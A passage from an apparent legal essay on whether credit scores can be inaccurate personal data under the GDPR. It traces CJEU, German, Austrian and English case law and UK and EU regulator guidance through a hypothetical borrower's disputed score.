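Anna's best argument is the general rule in paragraph 53. A score is meant to estimate the chance that someone will repay, so it fails in its purpose if a faulty weight makes that estimate badly wrong. This is the better reading because the Court introduced the cases in paragraph 54 with "for example", which means the list is open. On the bureau's reading, an assessment's purpose would also have no bearing on whether it is accurate.

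A faulty answer key is different from a harsh examiner, so allowing complaints about the key need not lead every disappointed candidate to ask a data protection authority to mark the exam again. Any competent accountant can see that the key is wrong, whereas two good examiners may disagree about how many points a clumsy answer deserves. In lending, the harshness comes mostly from the lender's cut-off, which Anna would not be challenging. She would complain that the bureau's figure does not match how borrowers like her behave, and repayment records can settle that.

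### Facts, value judgements and the burden of proof

The Court came closer to the German distinction between facts and value judgements in a case about Google. According to the CJEU's press release *Right to erasure (‘right to be forgotten’)* (2022), two managers of a group of investment companies wanted Google to remove links to critical articles from the results of searches for their names because, they said, the articles contained false claims. Germany's Federal Court of Justice suggested that people in their position should normally have to sue the publisher first, at least for a provisional ruling on whether the claims were true.

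In *TU and RE v Google*, the CJEU held that a person who wants Google to remove a link does not first need a court ruling against the publisher. She must show that the content, or a more than minor part of it, is "manifestly" inaccurate (paragraph 68), but she need only provide the evidence she can reasonably be expected to find. Google does not have to investigate the facts or hear the publisher. If the evidence does not make the inaccuracy obvious, Google may keep the link, and the person can turn to a data protection authority or a court.

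In paragraph 66, the passage that matters most for scores, the Court distinguished factual assertions from value judgements because one can demonstrate facts but cannot prove that a value judgement is true. It took this distinction from *Morice v. France*, a European Court of Human Rights judgment on free speech. A bureau that calls its score a value judgement can therefore cite the CJEU as well as German courts.

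The citation would give the bureau little support. The Court was interpreting the freedom of expression exception to the right to erasure, in a case about newspaper-style criticism of businesspeople. It did not say that a prediction is a value judgement. Its criterion is whether a statement can be proved, and repayment records can be used to test the 86%, but not a verdict that Anna is a poor risk.

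The rule on the burden of proof also fits a bureau badly. The CJEU did not require Google to investigate because the articles came from someone else, and because a search engine that had to check every complaint might remove truthful articles to avoid the work. A bureau calculates the score itself and holds the data needed to test it. The ruling's limit on what the complainant has to find applies more naturally to a bureau, since nobody can reasonably expect Anna to produce the repayment histories of thousands of strangers.

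### When a score is itself a decision

The CJEU dealt with credit scoring directly in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the *SCHUFA* judgment. A lender had refused OQ a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held on her and demanded that it erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that it only supplied information and its customers made the decisions. The data protection commissioner of Hesse declined to act against SCHUFA, and OQ went to court.

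The administrative court in Wiesbaden asked whether calculating the score is itself an automated decision under Article 22, which in principle prohibits such decisions if they significantly affect someone. The Court held that it is, if the customer "draws strongly" on the score. In paragraph 48, it relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks refuse almost every consumer whose score is too low. It explained in paragraph 63 that if calculating the score did not count as a decision, nobody would have to explain the refusal properly, because the bureau could say that it had decided nothing and the bank generally does not know how the score was calculated.

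Such scoring is therefore lawful only under one of the exceptions in Article 22: the decision is necessary for a contract, the data subject has explicitly consented, or a law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. In paragraph 66, the Court relied on recital 71 to hold that the safeguards in an authorising law *must* include the measures the recital says a controller *should* take, such as using appropriate statistical procedures. The Court thus made the content of a non-binding recital a condition for a valid national law on scoring.

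Paragraph 66 is the closest the Court has come to requiring a sound method, but the Court did not explain what makes a procedure "appropriate" or how small the risk of errors must be. The paragraph also covers only national laws that authorise automated decisions. If a loan officer makes the decision and gives the score little weight, the bureau's calculation may not be a decision under Article 22.

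In paragraph 67, the CJEU repeated that all processing of personal data must comply with the principles in Article 5, and that the controller must be able to demonstrate this. No national scoring law can set those principles aside. Together with *Nowak*, this gives Anna a good argument that the bureau must be able to show that her score is accurate for its purpose. The Court has not drawn that conclusion itself, because OQ's case was about Article 22.

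### What CK could find out about her score

An Austrian woman known as CK wanted a mobile phone contract, or an extension of one, that would have cost €10 a month. The operator refused because the credit bureau Dun & Bradstreet Austria had assessed her automatically and found her not creditworthy enough. The Austrian data protection authority ordered the bureau to explain the logic behind the assessment. The bureau invoked trade secrecy, but in 2019 a federal court held that it had told CK too little. The bureau had given her a score and said that it had weighted certain socio-demographic data about her equally.

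The City of Vienna, which was responsible for enforcing that ruling, thought the bureau had done enough. CK challenged this before the Vienna Administrative Court, which noticed that the score and other details the bureau had sent her did not fit the refusal. They suggested very good credit standing, yet she had actually been assessed as too risky for payments of €10 a month.

The court appointed an expert to say what the bureau should disclose. The expert's list included the data about CK that went into the score, the formula, the value she received for each factor, and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also wanted a list of the scores the same formula had produced in the six months before and after hers, so that CK could check this information.

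In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the CJEU gave CK a right to an explanation, though not to everything on the expert's list. Under paragraph 58, a person in CK's position can demand an explanation of the procedure and principles that the bureau "actually applied" to her data. She must be able to understand which of her data it used. The bureau cannot satisfy this duty by sending her a complicated formula or a description of every step, since neither is concise and intelligible. Paragraph 62 suggests that it might be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result.

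Anna's bureau could give her such an explanation by telling her that her probability would be 94% instead of 86% if her oldest account were more than two years old. She could then check whether the bureau has the right opening date, but not whether the deduction for a young account is justified. With the correct deduction of 0.3, her probability would be 92%, and an older account would still raise it to 94%. She would need other borrowers' repayment records to know whether her short history should lower her probability by eight percentage points or two.

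The judgment therefore lets a person check some kinds of accuracy but not others:

- She can check the facts in her file. Paragraph 63 bases this on the general right of access in Article 15(1), which exists partly so that people can make sure their data are correct.
- She can see the score that the bureau actually sent to the company. If CK had received a different one, she was entitled to the real one under paragraph 64.
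- She can have a discrepancy between two scores explained. Paragraph 65 requires the bureau to tell CK how it reached the result that led to the refusal.
- She cannot find out from any of this how often the bureau's predictions come true.

The expert's list of other scores might have shown whether the bureau had applied the same formula to CK as to everyone else, but without a record of who later paid their bills, it could not have shown how well the formula predicted payment.

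Under paragraph 74 of the ruling on trade secrets, a bureau that believes an explanation would reveal a trade secret or other people's data must give the material to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the person may see. The CJEU also found that an Austrian provision that generally ruled out access to trade secrets was incompatible with the GDPR. Authorities can also demand from a controller all the information they need for their work. An authority could therefore compare a bureau's scores with actual repayments, which CK could not do, but the CJEU did not say that it has to.

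### The evidence a person can be asked for

*YS*, *Nowak* and the two scoring cases left open how much proof Article 16 requires from someone who wants their data corrected. The Court dealt with this question in a case about an asylum register. Agence Europe's *Rectification of gender identity data cannot be made conditional on proof* describes an Iranian who had received refugee status in Hungary because of their transgender identity and had certificates from specialists in psychiatry and gynaecology. The register still recorded the wrong gender, and the Hungarian authority's practice was to demand proof of gender reassignment surgery before changing the entry.

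In *Case C-247/23, Deldits* (2025), the CJEU held that an authority must correct an entry on gender identity that is inaccurate under Article 5(1)(d). Accuracy again depended on the purpose of the data. According to Eunews (2025), if the entry's purpose is to identify a person, the relevant gender identity is the one the person lives in, not the one assigned at birth.

The authority may ask for "relevant and sufficient evidence that may reasonably be required" to establish the inaccuracy, but never for proof of surgery. The Court's reasons, reproduced in the EU Fundamental Rights Agency's *CJEU Case C-247/23 / Judgment* (2025), were that Hungary required this proof only as an administrative practice, with no legislation allowing it, and that the practice violated the essence of the rights to bodily integrity and private life.

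This standard is more favourable to data subjects than the "objectively verifiable evidence" that Häuselmann and Custers had pieced together the year before. A person knows their own lived identity best, and the Court did not let the state insist on a physical fact instead. That should help someone who disputes a program's guess about her emotions. Häuselmann and Custers had feared that her own account would count for nothing. But the Court's reasons for ruling out the surgical evidence concerned the human body, so they would not stop a bureau from asking for bank statements.

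The word "reasonably" helps Anna. A court could hold that she has done enough if she gives evidence that casts doubt on the score, such as a study showing that people with young accounts now default less often. The bureau would then have to answer with its own data. *Deldits* permits this approach but does not require it, and the case concerned a single entry with a definite correct value, whereas Anna can give reasons to doubt 86% without being able to name the right figure.

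A later Hungarian case shows that an entry's accuracy can depend on what the entry is meant to record. The blog EU Law Analysis (2026) describes a woman's request to change the entry "sex" in the national address register. Citing *Deldits*, she argued that the entry should reflect the gender in which she lives, because the register records "sex" and not "sex at birth". Scores can be disputed in the same way. If "86%" means the share of similar borrowers who repaid, Anna needs evidence about those borrowers to dispute it. If it is a claim about Anna, her own circumstances may also count, including her reasons for avoiding credit.

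### What the Court has left undecided

The Court has never ruled on how reliable a method must be. Its 2026 judgment in *Brillen Rottler* concerned a German optician that had refused to show a man living in Austria the data he had entered on its website. According to Agence Europe's *EU Court of Justice clarifies concept of ‘abusive’ request for access*, a company may refuse a request made only to seek compensation for an alleged breach of the GDPR. This should not affect people who request access to check their scores.

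Janal (2026), in *Der Ineffektivitätsgrundsatz in der deutschen Schufa-Rechtsprechung*, counts three central judgments of the Court on credit bureaus, from 2023 and 2025. National judges are still working out what these require. Most recently, in October 2026, Germany's Federal Court of Justice sent four SCHUFA cases, which were also about how much a bureau must explain, back to the court in Dresden (ntv, *Auskunft über Schufa-Score*, 2026).

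A national court would have to ask the Court of Justice to decide whether a score can be inaccurate when the facts behind it are correct and the bureau made no calculation error. *Nowak* and *SCHUFA* give the Court enough support to say yes, although the bureau would rely on *YS* and on the remark about value judgements in the Google case.

The Court would find it harder to say how good the formula has to be. A lender can refuse people who would have repaid or lend to people who will not, and reducing one kind of error usually increases the other. A lender that accepted everybody would never wrongly refuse anyone, but many of its loans would fail. The Court would have to decide how much each kind of error matters.

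It would also have to decide whose purpose counts. Scoring 86% instead of 92% would lose Anna the loan at the lender that requires 90%, but make no difference at the one that requires 75%. *Nowak* ties accuracy to the purpose of the data, but a bureau sells the same score to both lenders, and the Court has not said whether the score must be accurate enough for the more demanding one.

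## How national courts have treated challenges to credit scores

The CJEU has left open whether a score can be inaccurate when the facts behind it are correct. In August 2025, the regional court in Landshut, Bavaria, held that it cannot, because a credit score is a value judgement, an assessment that nobody can prove true or false, and such a judgement is never "incorrect". Three months earlier, the regional court in Bayreuth, also in Bavaria, had called a score a statement of fact.

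### A score of 20.22

The claimant at the Landshut regional court (*Landgericht*, or LG) had paid two debts late. One was a phone bill of about €1,300, which he settled almost four years after his creditor had obtained an enforceable title against him. The other was a shortfall of about €760 on a car loan, which he settled nearly a year after the first reminder. According to LG Landshut's *Keine Berichtigung von Score-Werten* (2025), he disputed neither debt. SCHUFA recorded both as serious payment defaults. His base score, a general figure that SCHUFA calculates for consumers, was 20.22 out of 100.

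The claimant argued that SCHUFA should have deleted the entries as soon as he had paid, or six months later at most, and that a score calculated from data kept too long was inaccurate. By the hearing, SCHUFA had deleted both entries because its usual three-year storage period had ended, but he still wanted his scores corrected. The court read this generously, as a request for SCHUFA to recalculate the scores without the deleted entries rather than to set them at a particular figure. It rejected the request in a single sentence, holding that scores are value judgements, which by their nature cannot be "incorrect". It cited a 2014 ruling of the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, and did not mention *Nowak*.

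This reasoning doesn't fit a request for a new calculation without two entries. The person making the request wants the bureau to apply its own formula to the data it still holds. That is arithmetic, and it doesn't require a judge to declare an opinion false.

The court could have dismissed the request on a simpler ground, because the claimant was probably getting what he wanted anyway. In a case before Munich's higher regional court (*Oberlandesgericht*, or OLG), the bureau said that it calculates a score on the day a customer asks for one, which nobody disputed (OLG München, *Kein Unterlassungsanspruch gegen automatisiertes Scoring*, 2025). If so, entries that SCHUFA had deleted could no longer lower the claimant's new scores.

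SCHUFA's own defence is also hard to reconcile with the court's holding that a score cannot be inaccurate. SCHUFA justified the three-year storage period by arguing that people who have settled a default are still more likely to default again three years later, and that deleting entries sooner would make its forecasts considerably worse. In making this argument, SCHUFA relied on its scores having a measurable predictive accuracy.

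### What the Federal Court decided in 2014

The 2014 ruling (VI ZR 156/13) was about access to information. According to a summary by Baden-Württemberg's data protection authority (LfDI Baden-Württemberg, 2014), a woman was at first unable to finance a car because of an incorrect SCHUFA report. SCHUFA sent her a credit report and an overview of the data it had used to calculate her probabilities, and she sued for more information. The Federal Court held that a bureau must tell people which of their data it stores and uses in the calculation, but it denied her any further information.

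The judges reasoned that disclosure should let a person see which circumstances went into the assessment, so that she can respond to them. They thought she could do this without knowing the weights or the groups of people with whom SCHUFA had compared her. The legislature had also wanted to keep the formula secret. The judges were applying the old German data protection act, which the GDPR has since replaced.

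The ruling is weak authority for the Landshut judgment because the woman wanted information, whereas the Landshut claimant wanted a correction. The Federal Court also decided her case in 2014, before the GDPR and *Nowak*.

The idea that a score is a value judgement comes from free speech law. LfDI Baden-Württemberg (2021) explains that the German constitution lets everyone express an opinion, even if it is irrational or nobody shares it, so courts and regulators generally cannot review opinions. Although a score mixes facts with evaluation, the authority treats it as a value judgement overall, but one that needs a sufficient basis in data.

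That rule makes sense for a restaurant review, because a critic should not have to prove in court that a dish was bland. But a credit bureau sells its assessments to companies that use them to decide whether to deal with someone, and it advertises them as statistically sound. The accuracy principle also has a different purpose from free speech law, which governs the opinions people may express. The principle requires organisations to make the records they keep on people good enough for their use.

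### Why the Munich appeal court agreed with the result

The Landshut claimant appealed. In January 2026, the Munich judges said they intended to reject the appeal without a hearing because it obviously had no prospect of success. Their notice, *Speicherfrist für Zahlungsstörungen* (OLG München, 2026), is almost entirely about how long a bureau may keep a record of a settled debt.

The claimant had relied on the shorter deletion periods for public debtor registers, but a month earlier the Federal Court had held that these do not apply to defaults that creditors report directly to a bureau. Heise online's *Credit data storage* calls that ruling, which overturned a Cologne judgment, a partial victory for SCHUFA. The Federal Court accepted the bureaus' own code of conduct as a fair balance in general, but allowed for shorter periods in special circumstances. The code sets a period of three years,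 or 18 months if the debtor pays within 100 days of the report to the bureau and meets other conditions. The Landshut claimant had missed that deadline in both cases. The Munich court did not count refused loans and flats as special circumstances, because it regarded them as the typical consequence of negative entries.

The request for corrected scores failed for the same reason. SCHUFA could lawfully keep the entries for three years, so it did not have to calculate the scores without them during that time. The notice contains nothing on whether a score is a value judgement, so the Landshut claimant's defeat in Munich is not appellate authority for that doctrine. In February 2026 the same court rejected an appeal in a parallel case, reported as OLG München's *Anspruch auf Löschung von Zahlungsstörungsdaten und Berichtigung von Score-Werten* (2026).

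The storage argument is also easier to defend. A true entry about a late payment doesn't make a score inaccurate merely because the debtor has since paid, as long as the file records the payment and old defaults still help predict new ones. If they stopped helping, the entry would still be true, but the formula would give it too much weight.

### Whether the doctrine survives *Nowak*

The GDPR is EU law, so "inaccurate" must have the same meaning in every member state, and a category from German constitutional law cannot determine that meaning. In *Nowak*, the CJEU gave an example of an inaccurate examiner's comment, which rules out the Landshut court's claim that an assessment can *by its nature* never be incorrect.

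A narrower version of the doctrine might survive, in which nobody may review the assessment itself once the facts are right and the record correctly reproduces the result. The CJEU has not ruled this out, although its rule that accuracy depends on purpose counts against it.

A regional court may ask the CJEU about such a point, but a court of last instance generally must if the answer is unclear and affects the outcome. The Munich judges decided the Landshut case on storage periods, so the point made no difference there. Someone like Anna, who accepts every entry in her file and challenges only the formula, would raise it more directly.

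### False entries and new calculations

The doctrine gives a bureau little protection when a score rests on a false fact. German courts have long dealt with such scores by having the underlying entry corrected. BGH (2016), a Federal Court of Justice decision on whether a creditor could appeal, describes a typical order. The creditor had to withdraw a negative entry it had reported to SCHUFA and tell SCHUFA to restore the position as if the entry had never existed, including when calculating scores. The order could be made without deciding whether the old score was a fact or an opinion.

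The man whose probability fell to 88% because of a stranger's missed payment can use the same approach. He would be wise to demand that the entry be corrected and the score recalculated, without calling the old score "incorrect". The Landshut court might still reject his claim if it applied its wording literally, because it read the claim in that case as a request for recalculation too.

The doctrine could still do harm where lenders already have a score. Article 19 of the GDPR requires a controller to pass corrections on to everyone who received the data. The Landshut court found that lenders see only the score, not the entries behind it, although the Munich judges assumed in the 2025 case that the bureau also passes on information about past defaults. If the Landshut court is right, a lender that bought the 88% score never received the false entry, so the bureau would not have to tell it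 about the correction. If the score itself cannot be inaccurate, the bureau would have no correction to the score to report either, so the lender would hear nothing and could go on using 88%.

An unsound formula is harder to challenge, because there is no false entry to remove. If the doctrine held, Anna would have no right to correction in that case. She would have to argue that the bureau had breached its duty to show that its data are accurate enough for their purpose, and ask the data protection authority for help. No claimant in the published German decisions described here had asked a court to compare a bureau's predictions with what borrowers later did.

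### The score as a statement of fact in Bayreuth

LG Bayreuth's *Scoring als automatisierte Entscheidung im Einzelfall* (2025) describes a woman who applied to one bank after another for consumer loans of around €3,000 and was refused each time. She told the court that she felt like a leper. She wanted the credit bureau to stop scoring her automatically, pay damages and explain its calculations, but she did not ask it to correct a score.

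The bureau argued that it only supplied scores and that its customers made the decisions. In answering this argument, the Bayreuth court also rejected the Federal Court's earlier view that a score is a legally privileged opinion. It reasoned that a computer program has no right to free expression under the German constitution. It also reasoned that the score was a statement of fact on the bureau's own account, because the bureau described it as the result of a scientifically sound procedure that assigns a person to a group with the same predicted behaviour.

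The first reason is weak because the company that runs the program may have rights even though the program has none, just as a newspaper keeps its rights when it prints by machine. The second is much stronger, because a bureau that sells its scores as scientific cannot then defend them as opinion.

Elsewhere in the judgment, the court says a score means that the person belongs to a group whose members, taken together, meet their obligations at the stated rate. Either the assignment to the group or the rate can be wrong. Anna might not belong in the group, for example because the bureau has the wrong opening date for her account. Or the group might repay at 92% rather than 86%. On the Bayreuth view, she could challenge both, and she could prove the error in the rate with other people's repayment records.

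The court ordered the bureau to state, for each score that it had sent to a lender in the cases listed, which data it had used and what the score would have been without each piece of data. With the formula for Anna's score, the answer could look like this:

| What the bureau leaves out | Probability of repayment |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 86% |
| The deduction for her young account | 94% |
| The deduction for two recent applications | 93% |
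| Both deductions | 97% |

Outsiders can learn more from these figures than the court seems to have intended. It thought they could not use them to rebuild the bureau's system. But if a formula simply adds up weights, the weight of a young account is the difference between the log-odds at 94% and at 86%, or about 0.9. Anna could work this out with a pocket calculator. A real formula has more variables, which may also interact, so rebuilding it would take many such letters.

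She would then know the weight but not whether it was justified. The Bayreuth claimant had asked how informative the probability is to a lender. This was the closest the claimant came to asking whether the score was any good. The court refused the request, saying that a probability value is a probability value and that weighing it was a matter for the bureau's customers. This is the weakest part of the judgment, because the customers cannot weigh the score properly unless someone has checked it against outcomes. The court had also just given a reason to ask for that check when it called the score the result of a scientific procedure.

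The claimant received €3,000 in damages for her feeling of powerlessness. The court considered it fairly likely that the banks would have refused her even if the bureau had followed the rules. It also accepted that the number of a person's previous addresses may count in a score, because nobody had disputed the bureau's claim that people who move often are harder for creditors to reach or fail to pay more often. Such claims stand unless someone disputes them, and a claimant who did so could ask the bureau for its figures.

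### Proving that the score decided the matter

Most German cases before October 2026 were about automated decisions, not accuracy. After the CJEU's *SCHUFA* judgment, claimants argued that a score was itself a decision. Courts then asked them to prove that a lender had relied on the score, which is difficult for someone who cannot see how the lender made its decision.

In the 2025 case, OLG München expected the claimant to point to a specific contract that had failed because of the score. It doubted that lenders usually follow scores so closely, since the law also requires them to consider income and assets. A known default might be enough on its own for a lender to refuse, while a poor score that was visibly based on little data might not matter if the applicant had a steady income. A lender would probably not disregard Anna's 86% score for this reason, because it would not necessarily know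 how little data her file contained.

In *Keine Ansprüche gegen Auskunftei aufgrund der automatischen Erstellung eines Score-Werts* (2026), OLG Bamberg, which hears appeals from Bayreuth, went further. It held that there must be an automated decision that takes legal effect directly, without a third party intervening on its own responsibility. That is hard to reconcile with the CJEU's judgment, in a case where a bank received the score and then made the refusal.

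Claimants did better in the administrative courts. OQ, whose case had led to the CJEU's judgment, won in Wiesbaden in December 2025. According to IHK Saarland, a chamber of commerce, the court found SCHUFA's explanation of her score too general. It held that the Hessian data protection commissioner had to act against the company but could choose which measures to take.

### The four judgments of October 2026

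On 21 October 2026 the Federal Court decided four cases (I ZR 227/25 to 230/25) in which people wanted SCHUFA to explain their scores. *SCHUFA loses blanket trade secret defence at Germany's top civil court* (Rijo, 2026) describes the written reasons, which are almost identical in all four. In 2023 SCHUFA had sent each claimant a table of the scores it had passed on over the previous year, with a probability of payment for each score and a risk rating for each type of data, such as past defaults or length of credit history.

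*Auskunft zum SCHUFA-Score* (Pfitzer, 2026) reports that, in one of the tables, the probabilities SCHUFA had sent to the same bank ranged from 2.13% to 22.43%. SCHUFA's letter did not explain the difference. SCHUFA may have used different formulas for different products, or a default may have entered or left the file between two enquiries. The variation could also be a sign of an error. The recipient wanted to know more because the table did not show which explanation was right.

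The regional court in Chemnitz dismissed this man's claim for an explanation. The appeal court in Dresden partly sided with the claimants and ordered SCHUFA to disclose, among other things, how it had weighted their data. SCHUFA appealed successfully in all four cases, and the Federal Court set aside the parts of the Dresden judgments that had gone against the company and sent the cases back. The Dresden court must now examine whether each score really determined a decision about a contract, and the claimants must reword two parts of their requests that the Federal Court found too vague.

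SCHUFA won the appeals, but the reasons give claimants two advantages for the new hearings:

- If a score did decide the matter, SCHUFA must explain how it rated each type of data and how it weighed these ratings against each other. It cannot refuse merely by calling its method a trade secret, which was the defence that the 2014 ruling had supported.
- The Federal Court made it easier to prove that a score decided the matter. Pfitzer writes that it is enough if the refusal followed soon after SCHUFA sent the score. The lawyer Hubrig (2026), in *Transparenz erst, wenn es wehtut*, compares this to lightning and thunder: if one closely follows the other, courts presume a connection. Rijo counts six appeal courts that the judges named as having asked too much of consumers.

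Anna could use both. Her lender requested her score and turned her down shortly afterwards, so a court would presume that the score was the reason unless the bureau showed otherwise. The Landshut claimant would have had more trouble, because he could not produce any refusal letters and was not sure whether he had a job when the banks rejected him.

### What a claimant can find out about a score's soundness

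SCHUFA's types of data include the length of a person's credit history and their credit activity over the past year, which correspond to the two deductions in Anna's score. From an explanation under the October rulings, Anna should learn how badly she was rated on each and how much each rating counted. She could then check whether the ratings match the facts in her file. If two scores for the same bank differed widely, she could ask which rating or weight had changed. She could also discover that she was refused the loan because of a factor she considers trivial, and she could show the explanation to a statistician or a consumer organisation.

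None of this would tell Anna how often people with her score repay. The Federal Court required an explanation of how SCHUFA had calculated the scores, but not evidence that the calculation works. An explanation does make it easier to ask for that evidence. While the weights are secret, Anna can only say that the formula seems unfair. Once she knows that a young account counted for slightly more than half of her deductions, she can cite research on young accounts and ask the bureau to respond. A court that took the duty to demonstrate accuracy seriously could then expect the bureau to produce its own repayment figures.

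The explanation also comes late. Hubrig objects that people can inspect the method only after they have lost a loan or a flat, which reduces the right of access to a tool for limiting damage. The objection is particularly strong for accuracy, because Articles 5(1)(d) and 16 apply even if nobody has been refused anything. A score that no lender has used yet is still personal data and must be accurate for its purpose. Under the October rulings, Anna cannot examine the weights until the score has harmed her, although she has a right to an accurate score from the start.

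People who ask SCHUFA about themselves usually receive their base score. The Federal Court questioned whether the right to an explanation covers this score. SCHUFA does not send it to lenders, so no lender can base a decision on it, but a misleading base score is still a problem for a consumer who plans her finances around it.

All four cases concern scores from an older system. In spring 2026, SCHUFA began moving to a new score, which it presents as more transparent, and a new German provision on scoring took effect on 20 November. Hubrig argues that the rulings will remain important because they interpret the GDPR, which also applies to the new score.

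### The same threshold in Austria

Austria's highest administrative court set a similar condition in June 2026, but without the German presumption. A man wanted a credit bureau to explain the score that a mail-order company had requested in April 2019, possibly to decide whether to let him pay by invoice or in instalments. A lower court had sided with him because such scores are a decisive factor in how the company treats its customers. The bureau asked whether it was enough that it had perhaps contributed "somehow, somewhere, sometime" to an automated decision.

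The Verwaltungsgerichtshof agreed with the bureau and annulled the ruling. A right to an explanation exists only if a specific decision rested on the score and significantly affected the person, and the lower court had not established whether the company had decided anything about this man. A general finding about how the bureau's customers use scores could not establish that. The judges did not discuss what evidence would be enough, so an Austrian court could still infer from the timing that a decision rested on the score, as in Germany. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, CK could point to a specific decision because the phone company had refused her a contract.

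This decision, like the German decisions of October, is about access. Neither court had to decide whether the score was accurate, and neither would necessarily have examined the formula even if the claimant had won.

### Reasonable care in England

The English Court of Appeal considered an inaccurate credit file in *Smeaton v Equifax* in 2013. A court had made a bankruptcy order against Mr Smeaton and rescinded it in 2002, but the credit bureau Equifax still listed the bankruptcy in 2006. He blamed the entry for his company's failure to obtain a loan. The trial judge found Equifax liable, but the Court of Appeal overturned that decision. It held that the accuracy principle in the Data Protection Act 1998 required Equifax to take reasonable care, and did not impose an absolute duty to keep every entry correct. Equifax had relied on official notices of bankruptcies, and no comparable system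 existed for announcing that a court had rescinded one. The judges also found that the entry had not caused Mr Smeaton's loss.

A bureau would have difficulty relying on *Smeaton* today. The 1998 Act contained a defence for data that accurately recorded what someone else had supplied, provided that the organisation had taken reasonable steps to ensure the data were accurate. The GDPR has no such defence, and under it even a careful controller can hold inaccurate data. An English court would therefore have to reconsider *Smeaton* under the UK's version of the GDPR, and the case would not bind a court in the EU anyway.

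The case also concerned a fact that Equifax had taken from elsewhere, whereas a bureau produces its own scores. Equifax could not easily have learned of a court order that nobody had announced. But a bureau that predicts repayment later receives reports of who repaid, at least among the people who got credit, and can check its predictions against them. Even if the law required only reasonable care, a bureau that never checked would struggle to show that it had taken such care.

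## How data protection authorities apply accuracy to predictions

Anna can complain to a data protection authority instead of going to court. The authority can make the bureau hand over the repayment records she would need to test her score. If the records confirm that the formula deducts too much for a young account, the UK's authority would probably call the scoring unfair. Spain's authority would have good grounds to call the score itself inaccurate, which would give Anna a stronger claim to a new one.

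### Accuracy and statistical accuracy in the UK

The British approach depends on a distinction in the ICO's *What do we need to know about accuracy and statistical accuracy?* (2023), part of its AI guidance. "Accuracy" means the legal principle, which in British law concerns facts. The Data Protection Act 2018 defines inaccurate data as "incorrect or misleading as to any matter of fact". "Statistical accuracy" means how often a system guesses correctly when tested on cases with known answers.

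The ICO applies the accuracy principle to a system's outputs as well as its inputs, but it regards many outputs as "statistically informed guesses" rather than facts. A controller should label them as guesses and record which system produced them and from what data. If the controller later learns that the data were wrong or the system was flawed, it should record that too. The data subject can also ask the controller to note evidence against an inference, so that anyone relying on the record sees both the inference and that evidence.

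How good predictions must be is mainly a question of fairness, the principle that controllers should not use data in ways that people would not reasonably expect or that harm them without justification. The ICO wants systems to be "sufficiently statistically accurate" for their purpose, but gives no figure. It warns that some systems are too inaccurate to justify using at all. In March 2023 it moved this text from its chapter on fairness to a new one on accuracy, but it kept the content and still treats statistical accuracy as a condition of fairness. The guidance has been under review since the Data (Use and Access) Act passed in June 2025.

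Several of the ICO's practical demands would help Anna. In her example, the deduction is too large because people with short records default less often than they used to, a change statisticians call drift. The ICO expects controllers to check for drift regularly, decide in advance how much of it should lead to retraining, and monitor more often where a wrong output does more harm. It also expects a company that buys an AI system to test the seller's claims. By the same logic, a lender should ask a bureau for test results before relying on its scores.

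An accuracy test is reliable only if the known answers it uses are correct, so the ICO's *Statistical accuracy*, part of its audit toolkit, includes a check that the test cases are labelled correctly. If a bureau counts a disputed phone bill as a default, a formula that predicts "default" for that customer will look right even though it may be wrong.

In its general guidance on accuracy, the ICO also says that a credit score is not an opinion, because it results from statistical analysis rather than anyone's subjective view. The Landshut court held the opposite. The ICO contrasts scores with a doctor's first diagnosis, which remains an accurate record of what the doctor thought even after tests disprove it. But although the ICO does not treat scores as opinions, it asks only that the data underlying them be accurate and adequate.

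The ICO's newer guidance for online platforms, *How do we ensure the accuracy of personal information*, distinguishes records of what a user did from predictions of what she will do. A platform's record that a user broke its rules must be accurate, and the platform must take reasonable steps to correct or erase it if she shows that she did not break them. If a profiling tool predicts that she is likely to break the rules, the platform should label the result as a guess.

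Anna's 86% is partly a guess about whether she will repay and partly a factual claim about how often similar borrowers do. A label can make clear that nobody knows whether she will repay. But if similar borrowers actually repay at a rate of 92%, the score arguably meets the British definition of inaccurate data, because it misleads a lender about a matter of fact. The ICO's category of "guesses" covers both kinds of uncertainty and so obscures an error that the bureau could correct.

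### The EU guidelines on profiling and on design

In 2018 the EU's data protection authorities issued joint guidelines on profiling (WP251), which treat statistical quality as part of accuracy under Article 5(1)(d). The authorities advise controllers to consider accuracy when collecting data, analysing them, building a profile and applying it to someone. They warn that a dataset may be unrepresentative, or the analysis biased, even if every record is correct. PANELFIT's *Ensuring accuracy of personal data*, guidance from an EU-funded research project, reasonably concludes that the principle also covers "the accuracy of the analytics performed".

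WP251 also extends the rights to rectification and erasure to the profile or score itself. In one of its examples, a doctor's surgery's computer puts a patient in the group most likely to develop heart disease. According to the guidelines, this profile isn't necessarily inaccurate if he never develops the disease, because it is only a claim that he is more likely to, which may be statistically correct. He can still add a supplementary statement, for example one based on a better model that uses more of his data.

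The example rules out Anna's simplest complaint, that the score must be wrong because she always pays. It supports her better complaint, that the score is statistically incorrect because her group repays at 92% rather than 86%. The example implies that a profile can be statistically incorrect as well as statistically correct, although the authorities did not spell this out.

The authorities returned to the subject in their guidelines on Article 25 of the GDPR, which requires controllers to build data protection into their systems from the start. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), in which the national authorities sit, published a draft in November 2019 and the final text in October 2020. The Danish edition is EDPB's *Retningslinjer 4/2019 om artikel 25* (2020). In the chapter on accuracy, the EDPB calls for data that are as accurate as their purpose requires, and lists reducing false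 positives and false negatives among the measures that serve this aim. The ICO discusses the same two kinds of error in connection with fairness.

In one example from these guidelines, which is close to credit scoring, an insurance company wants to use AI to help estimate customers' risk. It trains the system on reliable data from a representative group of customers, tests the results for reliability and discrimination before using them, and keeps reviewing them afterwards, adjusting the algorithm if necessary. A bureau that followed this example would discover by itself that its deduction for young accounts had become too large. But the guidelines do not set a minimum result for the insurer's tests.

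PANELFIT's *Right to Rectification* accepts the wider reading of the accuracy principle but confines the right to rectification in Article 16 to objective and factual data, such as the spelling of a name. On that view, a bureau could breach its duty of accuracy by using a bad formula, but the people it scored would have no right to have their scores corrected. WP251's wider reading of the right is more convincing, because Articles 5(1)(d) and 16 both use the word "inaccurate" and nothing in the GDPR suggests that it has two meanings.

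### Fitness for purpose in Spain

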